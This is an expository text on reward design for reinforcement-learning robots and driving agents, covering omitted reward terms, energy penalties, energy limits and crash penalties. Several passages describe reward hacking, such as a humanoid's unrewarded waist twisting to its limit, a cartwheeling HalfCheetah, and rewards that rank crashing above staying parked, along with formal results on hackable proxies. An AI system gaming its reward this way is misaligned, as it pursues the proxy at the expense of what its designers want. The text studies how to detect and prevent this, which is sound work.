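Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used PPO to train a controller that moved ten leg joints and one waist joint of a simulated humanoid. For rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist because it came from the settings for a different robot, which turns at the hips. The waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for 100% of the time steps.

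The training logs gave no warning. The logged reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected controller, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases, against 5.3%. Someone choosing between the two controllers on these figures would have picked the twisted one. (The correction changed the reward function, so the two reward totals may not be strictly comparable, but the fall rates do not have that problem.)

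Bora explains the result using a function $g(q)$, the effect of the waist angle $q$ on everything the reward includes, such as balance. If $g$ rises steadily across the range, the best angle is the upper limit, however gentle the slope.

A quadratic penalty, $-\mu(q - q_0)^2$, where $q_0$ is the preferred angle, allows values in between, as a squared cost does for motor commands. If $g$ has a constant slope $c$, the best angle becomes

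$$q = q_0 + \frac{c}{2\mu},$$

or the nearest limit if that is out of range. Take a slope of 0.1 per radian and a preferred angle of zero. Without a penalty, the waist goes to its limit of 0.79 radians. With $\mu = 1$, it stops at 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The argument does need $g$ to lean one way throughout. If $g$ had a peak inside the range, the joint would settle there without any penalty.

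Bora's final version gives the controller a target waist angle and rewards it for matching that angle. The target is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians to either side. Bora recommends that the reward include every joint the controller can move. The evidence comes from one training lineage in simulation with a single random seed, so it can't show how often an unrewarded joint ends up at its limit.

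A second fault in the same humanoid shows that a quantity can have a term in the reward and still be almost free to change. The reward for following a speed command was

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c - v)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is now the commanded speed, $v$ is the actual speed and $\sigma = 0.5$. Designers like this formula because it is smooth and bounded. When the command is to stand still, it gives 1 at rest, 0.99 at 0.05 metres per second and 0.85 at 0.2. The curve is flat at the top, so a little drift costs next to nothing.

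If stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier, the controller will do it. If the benefit is 0.8 points for each metre per second of drift, the best speed is about 0.1 metres per second, and the robot creeps six metres in a minute. Bora's controller crept forward whenever it received a command to stand still.

The fix added a penalty proportional to $|v|$, applied only when the command was zero. Unlike the curve, this penalty rises at its full rate as soon as movement begins. Standing still is therefore better than drifting slightly, as long as the penalty per unit of speed exceeds the benefit. With a weight of 1.5, the drift was only 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second.

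### When can a designer safely drop a term?

Since nobody can include everything, it would help to know which terms a designer can leave out without risk. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for omissions that are safe whatever path the learning algorithm takes. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two controllers, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

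$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from some controller $\pi$ to another controller $\pi'$ raises the expected return under the proxy, $J_1$, but lowers the expected return under the true reward, $J_2$. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen, the robot may never clean it, but raising the proxy can't lower the true reward, because cleaning one more rewarded room gains at least as much as leaving the kitchen dirty loses. If the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. Roughly, omissions in this example are safe if the omitted rooms together are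 worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

Omitting a task from the reward can be safe when the robot acts deterministically but unsafe when it can act at random. For example, suppose the true reward gives one point each for cleaning the kitchen and the attic, and the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time has an expected proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4. A robot that never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time gets 0.5 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy return but cuts the true return by almost two thirds.

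Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If controllers can choose their actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all controllers identically or if one of them gives every controller the same return, which makes it useless for choosing between controllers.

The proof relies on the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

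where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Imagine a space in which every controller is a point given by these counts. A reward function is then an arrow showing the direction in which return rises fastest. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. Since controllers can vary their probabilities freely, there is a controller at the end of that step. Dropping a term from a reward nearly always turns the arrow.

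The result still holds for controllers restricted to be near-optimal or nearly deterministic. Restricting attention to a finite set of controllers avoids it, because such a set leaves gaps between them. For any reward and any finite set of controllers that do not all behave alike, there is a different, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first.

A designer who drops a term usually wants what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, a reward that makes some controllers tie when their true returns differ, but keeps all existing ties and never reverses a preference. If every controller on a finite list has a different true return, there is always a simplification that doesn't make them all tie, but it may not be the one the designer had in mind. In a problem with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that only certain controllers could be made to tie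 without making all of them tie.

These theorems cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't apply to HalfCheetah. But the freedom that causes the trouble is, if anything, greater in continuous control. For example, a robot that can clean 40% of an attic can reproduce the reversal above without randomness.

Unhackability is also a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it involves a controller that training would never produce. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would lead it to stop doing so. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice.

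However, designers can't easily predict what training will produce. Skalse and colleagues cite a HalfCheetah that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier controllers by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer who had seen only the earlier controllers might reasonably have thought that the reward didn't need to include posture.

### When omission does no harm

The exchange in Theorem 1 works only if reducing the omitted attribute allows more of a rewarded one. Without that trade-off, there is no reason for the attribute to change. For example, painting a robot a different colour would not make it faster, so a designer who cares about colour can safely leave it out of a reward for speed.

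An omitted quantity may also improve along with the proxy. A robot that keeps falling over cannot cover much ground, so a reward for distance usually encourages it to stay upright. Similarly, a reward for using little energy can produce a regular gait even though no reward term describes one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies such cases by writing the goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and examining $G$ when $M$ is very high. In the most favourable case, the goal and proxy remain correlated and the goal reaches its maximum. In the "benign" case, the correlation disappears but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the "strong" case, the goal declines as the proxy rises.

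Running upright might be a benign case. Among beginners, the faster runners are mostly the ones that stay on their feet. Experts all run upright, so speed no longer predicts posture among them, but their posture is still fine. The runner on its back and the cartwheeling runner show that this depends on upright running being the fastest way to move that training can find.

Sometimes the extreme value is also the best one. In another of Neth's examples, possible states satisfy $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$ alone. Maximising the proxy pushes $x$ to its minimum, and so does maximising true utility, because a unit of $y$ counts as much towards the limit of 5 as a unit of $x$ but adds twice as much utility. Likewise, a robot built for a single race might reasonably end up with no economy.

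A designer can't always tell which case applies by checking partway through training. In the table above, speed and economy first rise from 2 to 3.74 without increasing wear or reducing the safety margin, because the robot has spare resources. A designer who checked at that point would conclude that the omissions were harmless.

### Fixing the omitted attributes or updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any omitted attribute. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the table's example, low wear and safety margin would stay at 6, and speed and economy would stop at 3.74. The total would be 19.5, below the best possible 20 but far above 14.1. However, the designer has to know which attributes to hold fixed. A designer who could list every relevant attribute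 would have less reason to leave any out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain hard to apply reliably.

The other remedy is to update the proxy. A person inspects the state at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Updating alone does not guarantee a benefit, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute between inspections for a tiny gain in the proxy. In that worst case, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

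Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy, and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time between inspections. The person can then guarantee improvement by always rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so the person rewards the scarcest attributes first. The person would reward speed and economy until every attribute reached 5, and then stop at the best possible total. If the person can combine both remedies, changing the proxy over time and holding everything outside it fixed, the robot reaches the best state in this model from any starting point, given suitably curved utility and cost functions.

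Engineers do something similar when they watch a trained robot, notice a fault, add a term to the reward and train again. But this works only if somebody observes the omitted quantity. In Bora's humanoid, nobody would have known to correct the waist from the logged reward or the fall rate.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks how much a designer would have to specify in advance if nobody could update the reward later. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the best way of maximising them. Under its assumptions, a proxy that leads to acceptable results must contain at least

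$$\frac{D}{p}$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the probability of achieving a particular outcome for an agent that tries to, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most achievable outcome. $D$ measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance that results from maximising an arbitrary reward. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and the arbitrary reward leads to about 0.01, $D$ is roughly 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The number is so large because any particular good outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify a great many alternatives.

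The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but still no connection between groups. Rewards for robots break both assumptions, since a single torque penalty applies to every posture and speed. The theorem also does not cover HalfCheetah's reward, which depends directly on actions. The bound is therefore weak evidence about walking robots, and the paper describes most recorded reward hacking as benign and usually possible to patch. It focuses on far more capable agents, which could find more kinds of failure than anyone could rule out in advance.

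A further result, Goldilocks' Law, applies more naturally to robots. An untrained humanoid falls over, which is useless but does little damage. Under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on that if the optimisation is weak enough. The robot in the table follows the same pattern, doing best at a proxy value of 10 and worse at 14.1. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but does not show how to find them without knowing the true reward.

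## What changes when energy use is counted?

A reward for moving forward either leaves energy out or, like HalfCheetah's control cost, counts it crudely. Counting it properly can change how a robot moves. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move at a set speed. The robot moved by tapping its feet rapidly when the reward had no energy term, but learned to walk, trot or bounce, depending on the speed, when one was added. Later work has reduced the power that real robots use, but the size of the saving depends on the formula used for energy and its weight in the reward.

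### Five measures of energy

Squared actions are the simplest measure of energy use, but what they measure depends on what an action is. In HalfCheetah, actions are torque commands. On many walking robots, an action is instead a target angle for a joint, measured from the standing pose, and a simple built-in controller applies a torque proportional to the gap between the target and the actual angle. Fu and colleagues set this torque at 55 newton-metres per radian, so holding up a load that needs 10 newton-metres requires a target 0.18 radians beyond the actual angle. If the joint has sagged 0.18 radians from its standing pose, that target is the standing pose itself. The action and its penalty are then both zero, even though the motor is producing 10 newton-metres of torque.

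Squared torque does reflect this effort. A motor needs current to produce torque even when the joint isn't turning, and the current heats its windings. *SurGE* (2026), a paper on the design of legged robots, gives the heat as $\tau^2 R/K_t^2$, where $\tau$ is the torque, $R$ the resistance of the motor and $K_t$ its torque per ampere.

Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, $\tau\dot q$. It is the rate at which the motor does work on the joint, so it is zero when the joint is still.

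Electrical power is what the battery supplies. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, and fitted the formula

$$P \approx 43.9 + 0.494\sum_j \tau_j^2 + \sum_j \tau_j\dot q_j$$

in watts. The first term is what the robot draws with its motors idle, the second is heat and the third is mechanical power. (The heat rises a little as a motor warms up, and it is lower at the calf joints, which have extra gearing.)

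The table applies these measures to one hip or thigh joint that exerts 10 newton-metres, leaving out the idle power.

| What the joint does | Squared torque | Mechanical power | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a load still | 100 | 0 W | 49 W |
| Drives the leg at 5 radians per second | 100 | 50 W | 99 W |
| Brakes the leg at 5 radians per second | 100 | −50 W | −1 W |

A controller trained to minimise mechanical power can hold a load without penalty, even while the battery supplies 49 watts. If it is trained to minimise squared torque instead, the penalty is the same for holding, driving and braking at the same torque.

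Mechanical power is negative during braking because the torque opposes the motion. A reward that uses signed power, as Fu and colleagues' does, therefore gives the controller credit for braking. In a steady gait on level ground, that credit cannot exceed the penalty for positive work, at least in an accurate simulator. The robot ends each stride at the same height and speed as it began, so the net work its motors do equals the energy it loses to impacts and friction. But signed power can hide waste, because the total is zero when one joint pushes with 50 watts while another resists with 50 watts.

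Whether to subtract braking energy from the total depends on the hardware. Ségas and colleagues' formula subtracts it because it flows back into the Go2's electrical supply. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) assumes that the motors of current four-legged robots typically waste it, and so counts only positive power. Other researchers use the absolute value of power, which penalizes braking as much as driving. If a joint drives at 50 watts for one second and then brakes at 50 watts for one second, the signed total is 0 joules, the positive total is 50 and the absolute total is 100.

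Cost of transport makes robots of different sizes comparable by dividing energy by weight and distance:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{E}{mgd}.$$

The Go2 had a ratio of 0.71 when carrying a 5-kilogram load, so each metre of walking took as much energy as lifting the robot and its load 71 centimetres. The ratio becomes infinite for a robot that stands still, and it is as ambiguous as $E$.

### Walking, trotting and bouncing

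Fu and colleagues used a short reward with three parts:

$$r = \underbrace{-20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2}_{\text{speed and direction}}\;\underbrace{-\;0.04\sum_j \tau_j\dot q_j}_{\text{energy}}\;+\underbrace{20\,v^*}_{\text{survival bonus}}$$

Here $v^*$ is the target speed, $v_x$ the forward speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. No term refers to gait, foot placement or smoothness. The researchers used PPO to train a separate controller for each of three target speeds on a simulated Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot.

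The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, putting down one foot at a time. It trotted at 0.9 metres per second, with diagonally opposite feet landing together, and bounced at 1.5, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The baseline was a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement with a physics model. It followed a gait set by hand for each speed and did not optimise for energy. The energy figures are per metre, apparently in joules.

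| Target speed | Gait | Learned controller | Model-predictive controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

The energy saving at the highest speed is too small to mean much, since the learned controller also ran about 3% slower. The larger savings are relative to a controller that was not designed to save energy, so they do not show that reinforcement learning is the more energy-efficient method.

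A further test supports the idea that energy explains the choice of gait. When the researchers ran the model-predictive controller's three gaits at a range of speeds, walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds and bouncing at high speeds. Biologists had found the same pattern in horses. Several quantities that designers often penalise separately, including torque, foot slip and abrupt changes in torque, also fell during training, although the reward did not include them.

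Saving energy was not enough by itself, however. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs with the same reward produced tilted, unstable gaits. The successful controllers had trained on slightly bumpy ground, which forced them to lift their feet. Episodes also ended if the torso dropped below 28 centimetres or tipped too far, which ruled out many odd postures regardless of how much energy they used.

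On a physical A1, the feet touched down in the same order as in simulation. Average speeds over three trials were 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second, so the fastest controller overshot its target by 14%. The robot also walked and trotted with a kilogram of water bottles strapped to its back, twice the heaviest load in training. The researchers did not test the bounce with this load because the operator could not have caught the heavier robot quickly enough. They also did not measure energy on the robot, so the savings in the table are in simulated mechanical work, which excludes the heat from holding up the body.

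A single controller trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds, where trotting is inefficient. Bouncing would still have earned more reward at those speeds, so the failure came from the search. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning to move and learning several gaits at the same time. They solved the problem by first training the single controller to imitate the three specialist controllers, then gradually phasing out the imitation.

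### Why the energy weight is hard to set

Fu and colleagues' reward is simple enough to show what happens when the weight changes. Suppose the robot moves straight ahead at a speed $v$ no higher than the target and uses $E$ joules per metre. With an energy weight of $\alpha$, its reward per step is

$$-20(v^* - v) + 20v^* - \alpha E v = (20 - \alpha E)\,v.$$

If $\alpha E$ is below 20, going faster pays, up to the target speed. If it is above 20, the best speed is zero.

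With $\alpha = 0.04$, moving increases the reward as long as the robot uses less than 500 joules per metre. The trained gaits use between 31 and 91 joules per metre, well below this limit. An untrained robot that thrashes about and hardly advances can easily exceed it, which may be why the A1 learned to stand still, about 500 rounds into a training run of 15,000, before it learned to walk.

With a weight of 0.4, the limit drops to 50 joules per metre. Walking and trotting would still earn more reward than standing still, but a robot told to run at 1.5 metres per second would earn more by standing still than by bouncing. With a weight of 1, standing still would earn more than any of the three gaits. With a weight of 0.001, however, cutting the energy used in walking from 87 joules per metre to 31 would gain only 0.02 points per step, out of about 7, a difference that could easily be too small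 to affect training.

Experiments on other robots gave similar results. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that weights of 3 to 4 on power loss cut power use by more than 30%, but the robot followed the commanded speed less closely. Training failed with weights above 10. These values don't carry over to the A1, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the other reward terms. The right weight also depends on the task. *LoComposition* (2026) found that a higher weight on mechanical power made a four-legged robot more economical but less likely to spend energy on crossing difficult ground.

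### A limit instead of a weight

A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable amount of energy than a weight. The problem then becomes

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

where $J^R$ is the expected return without an energy term, $J^C$ the expected energy use and $b$ the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this into a reward with a penalty whose weight changes during training. It maximises

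$$J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big),$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of energy. After each update of the controller, the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J^C - b)\big).$$

The step size $\beta$ controls how fast the energy penalty $\lambda$ changes. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\beta$ is 0.001, the limit is 60 joules per episode and the robot uses 100. The new penalty is $0 + 0.001 \times (100 - 60) = 0.04$ points per joule. If the robot still uses 90 joules after this update, the penalty rises to 0.07. If it then uses 50, the penalty falls to 0.06. If the robot stays under the limit, the penalty eventually falls to 0 and no longer rewards using less energy.

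*ECO* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) applied this method to BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall that weighs 4.8 kilograms. It measured energy use as absolute mechanical power, summed over the leg joints. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules in 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. A second constraint required the left and right legs to move symmetrically. The example above uses the same settings, except that *ECO* used an optimiser that rescales each step.

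The comparison used ordinary PPO controllers trained with nine energy weights, from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights saved little energy, and high ones made the robot fall. With the energy limit, training settled at the target energy with almost no falls, on average over ten runs.

This is a little puzzling, because a multiplier that has settled is just a fixed weight. Perhaps the right weight lay between those the researchers tried. Timing may also matter, since the multiplier starts at zero and a robot can begin learning to walk before the energy penalty becomes large. Ahn and colleagues' smoothness penalty worked better for the same reason when it rose gradually. But the weight doesn't have to change during training. P3O, another method in the comparison, penalized energy use above the limit at a fixed weight and didn't penalize use below it. It also met the limit, though more slowly.

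On the physical robot, the three controllers walked at nearly the same speed, about 0.12 metres per second.

| Controller | Motor power |
|---|---|
| Model-predictive control | 9.12 W |
| PPO with an energy penalty | 3.91 W |
| ECO | 1.75 W |

Model-predictive control used 5.2 times as much power as ECO, and PPO used 2.2 times as much, though the paper's text gives these ratios as about 6 and 2.3. Each figure averages ten ten-second runs, which the researchers selected from a larger set to match speeds. The advantage over PPO was smaller in simulation, where ECO used 2.20 watts and PPO used 3.13. With ECO, the robot walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less bobbing, and in simulation it withstood pushes about as well as with PPO. ECO's energy measure excludes heat in the motors, so the battery savings could be quite different.

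The energy limit still needs tuning. Huang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose the lowest that let the robot learn to walk steadily in a reasonable time. Higher speeds needed higher limits. This search is easier to interpret than one over reward weights, because 60 joules means the same thing whatever else is in the reward. When they also limited self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the robot fell sooner and never met some of the limits.

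### Temporary help from gravity

The course of training can affect energy use even if the final reward stays the same. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, drew on simple machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors. Early in training, they tilted gravity by 5 degrees so that a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on level ground moved as if it were going downhill. They also added a penalty on positive mechanical work and a bonus for any forward speed within a broad band. They then phased out all three changes, and the last 44% of training used normal gravity and the same reward as the baseline, which included a small energy penalty.

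The final controllers had a lower cost of transport than the baseline, by 6.8% at 0.5 metres per second and 15.2% at 2 metres per second, averaged over five runs. Both followed the commanded speed about equally well. At 1 metre per second, the speed band and tilt together saved 2.1%, the speed band and work penalty saved 5.9%, and all three saved 9.7%. Every controller finished training on the same reward, so the baseline's extra energy use resulted from the solution its search reached and was not required by the reward.

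The gravity tilt that helped the robot had to be temporary and moderate. With a permanent tilt, the cost of transport at 2 metres per second doubled once the robot walked under normal gravity. With an initial tilt of 8 degrees, one run in three failed. The work penalty also needed the speed band. Without the band, some controllers moved on one leg, and others walked at a much higher cost of transport.

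On a physical G1, the method saved 4.5% when walking forwards, which was within the variation between trials. It saved 16.3% when both it and the baseline had a motion prior, an extra reward for resembling recorded human walking. There was no clear saving when walking backwards, with or without the prior. The researchers tested one controller per condition, over two to six short walks in each direction. Their cost of transport counts only absolute mechanical work, not heat or losses in the gears and electronics, so it cannot be compared with the Go2's 0.71. It also leaves out some of the energy used to hold a posture. Without the motion prior, the robot walked with its knees more bent, and holding them bent takes torque even when they are not moving.

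### Calibrated and learned electrical costs

A penalty on the size of a robot's actions makes little sense when the robot has very different kinds of motor. DoubleBee balances on two wheels and has two propellers that can lift part of its weight over a step. A propeller at full power uses far more electricity than a wheel at full power. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much electricity each kind of motor uses and built the results into the reward. The power a propeller draws is roughly proportional to thrust^1.5, so doubling the thrust takes about 2.8 times the power.

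The trained controller used little thrust while driving and more as it crossed an edge. On simulated 6-centimetre steps, it drew 286 watts and cleared at least one step in 40% of episodes. The best controller with constant thrust drew 391 watts and did so in 23%. A simpler rule that switched between two levels of thrust drew less power than either, at 264 watts, but cleared a step in 29% of episodes.

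Li and colleagues then varied the energy weight, starting each time from the same partly trained controller. They compared energy use only across episodes in which the robot climbed exactly one step, so that it would not appear more efficient just because it had stopped climbing.

| Energy weight | Energy for one step | Episodes clearing a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 J | 52.6% |
| 4 | 658 J | 39.8% |
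| 8 | 505 J | 11.8% |

The chosen weight of 4 reduced energy use by 11%, but it also reduced the number of successful climbs by about a quarter. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious a failed climb is. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could differ if training were repeated.

The physical robot climbed two 6-centimetre steps in eight of ten trials, drawing 275 watts from the battery on average. The penalty leaves out the motors that tilt the propellers and the other electronics. It also calculates wheel power from the commanded speed, so a wheel jammed against a step incurs no larger a penalty than one that spins freely. The same problem arises with a joint that holds a load still. It showed up on the physical robot, where a successful climb used 823 joules on average, while one attempt that ended with the robot wedged against a step used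 1,788.

Even a careful energy formula can predict real savings poorly. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) retrained a walking controller for the Unitree Go1 with a penalty on mechanical power plus heat, counting any motor's negative total as zero. They tested 24 of the resulting controllers on the robot. The best saved 5% to 12% of the battery power used for walking, depending on speed. Across the 24, however, controllers with larger predicted savings tended to save less in reality, and many used more power than the original controller.

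The researchers then replaced the formula with a neural network that predicted the battery current from torques and joint speeds, and retrained it on new measurements after each round. This saved 24% to 28%, or about 20% when the power that the robot draws with its motors idle is included.

A similar formula from Ségas and colleagues matched the Go2's measured power to within a few watts, so formulas of this kind can be accurate. Its constants were fitted to the robot's own battery data, and it gave full credit for braking. Nai and colleagues also tested their formula under harder conditions, because they trained controllers against it, and such training favours controllers that exploit the formula's errors.

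### When heat matters more than the battery

A robot may have to stop long before its battery is empty because a motor overheats. The Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C, so a gait that uses little energy overall can still cause a shutdown by overworking one joint.

Penalising temperature directly gives the learning algorithm almost no signal, because an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds, although it would eventually warm it by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalised the temperature that each motor would reach if the robot kept up its present gait for hours. They calculated this temperature from about a second of torques and joint speeds, and put most of the penalty on the hottest motors.

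With a 5-kilogram load at 1 metre per second, the baseline controller overheated after 19 minutes. The new controller, tested in a room 4 degrees warmer, walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and drew 142 watts instead of 244. In simulation, the new controller's errors in following the commanded speed on stairs were 18% to 19% larger than the baseline's.

The baseline's reward already penalised mechanical power, yet the robot walked in a crouch. Crouching takes constant torque but little movement, so a penalty on mechanical power does little to discourage it. The baseline also had a reward term for body height, which may have contributed. The new controller stood straighter without any term for height.

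Penalizing torque alone might have produced much of the improvement. In simulation with the same load, the hottest motor was heading for 131 °C under the baseline, 80 °C with a strong penalty on squared torque added, and 72 °C with the temperature reward. The last figure was nearly 5 °C too low for the real robot. If the same error applied to the squared-torque controller, its hottest motor would settle at about 85 °C, just below the shutdown temperature, but the researchers did not test that controller on the robot.

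## How should safety enter the objective?

Safety is often the most important thing that a reward for moving forward leaves out. A designer can add a penalty for each accident, which trades accidents off against progress, or set a limit on accidents separately from the reward, as *ECO* did for energy. Published penalties for crashes have often been far too small. Limits can fail too, because a controller can meet one on average and still have occasional disasters.

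### The price of a crash

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points if it crashes. A car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2 and a car that stays parked scores 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher. Knox and colleagues looked for this fault in published rewards, assuming that everyone concerned would rather have a car stay parked than crash.

With a penalty of 20 points, the crash scores −15 and the order is right, but the reward may still accept far too much risk. Knox and colleagues' next test finds the indifference point, the success probability $p$ at which the reward rates driving and staying parked equally:

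$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the return for each outcome. In the example, $0 = 10p - 15(1-p)$, so $p = 0.6$. The reward favours driving when fewer than 40% of trips end in a crash. At 40%, the car completes 1.5 trips per crash on average and drives half of another before crashing, so it crashes once every 20 kilometres.

If a parked car scores 0 and each kilometre earns 1 point, a collision penalty of $C$ points gives an indifference point of $C$ kilometres per collision, so a penalty of 20 gives 20 kilometres. A designer who wants at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes therefore needs a penalty of 100,000 points, 10,000 times what a successful trip earns.

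Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Crashes were impossible in one of the ten tasks. In the other nine, seven of the reward functions gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to staying parked, although one of those seven was for a racing game.

Some reward functions penalized collisions very lightly. An early reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The agent still benefited from avoiding crashes, but mainly because a crash ended the trip and any further progress reward. Another reward deducted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and gave 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 kilometres per hour, so the penalty for hitting someone equalled the reward for about 0.17 seconds of driving at that speed.

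The two rewards that ranked the outcomes correctly were for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and for a car turning left at an intersection.

| Reward | Crash | Parked | Success | Crash rate at indifference | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% | 1.02 km |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, which fits their other figures.)

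Neither reward comes close to a human standard of safety. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, even under the stricter one, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable.

The distances are not quite comparable with human averages because the test routes were only 40 and 20 metres long and consisted of intersections and curves, where crashes are probably more common than on an average stretch of road. The result also depends on the score for staying parked. LeTS-Drive's parked car loses 120 points because the reward deducts points for elapsed time, up to a two-minute limit. If it scored 0 instead, staying parked would score higher than even a successful trip. But a reward is plainly too lenient if driving scores as well as staying parked even when one left turn in six ends in a crash, however one converts that rate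 to kilometres.

One defence of small penalties is that large ones can teach an inexperienced controller not to move at all. Seyde and colleagues found a similar effect with penalties on large actions. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This changes only the training reward, not how bad a crash is judged to be.

Code that clips rewards, or limits them to a set range, can also remove most of a large penalty. Knox warns about clipping in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If the reward is −1,000,000 for a crash and 1 for arriving, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the crash penalty only as large as the reward for arriving.

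### What the other checks found

The two comparisons are among eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for reward functions. Failing any of the first four in the table shows a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how to drive, not for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
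| Preference order | A worse trip with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | Too much risk accepted | The other 2 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more reward | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes with no term | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for one outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Reward tuned to help the learner | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
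| Incomplete description | Reward, discount, time step or ending rule not stated | 9 of 10 papers |

The check for missing attributes needs particular care because a missing attribute does not show up in the return, as with the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid. The designer has to first list what matters and then compare the list with the reward formula. For example, none of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues describe in detail has a term for fuel.

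A term labelled "collision" can also leave out most of what makes collisions bad. Five of the ten rewards give every crash the same penalty, regardless of severity. One of those five deducts 50 points for a crash and 50 for running out of time. The LeTS-Drive penalty does rise with the square of the car's speed, but at a given speed it is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a wall.

Miles per collision, which people sometimes calculate from the crash reports that California requires, covers only two of the eight driving attributes that Knox and colleagues list. Penalising an agent for any change to its surroundings might prevent some harms that the objective omits, but Knox and colleagues caution that this can distort behaviour in the same way as reward shaping.

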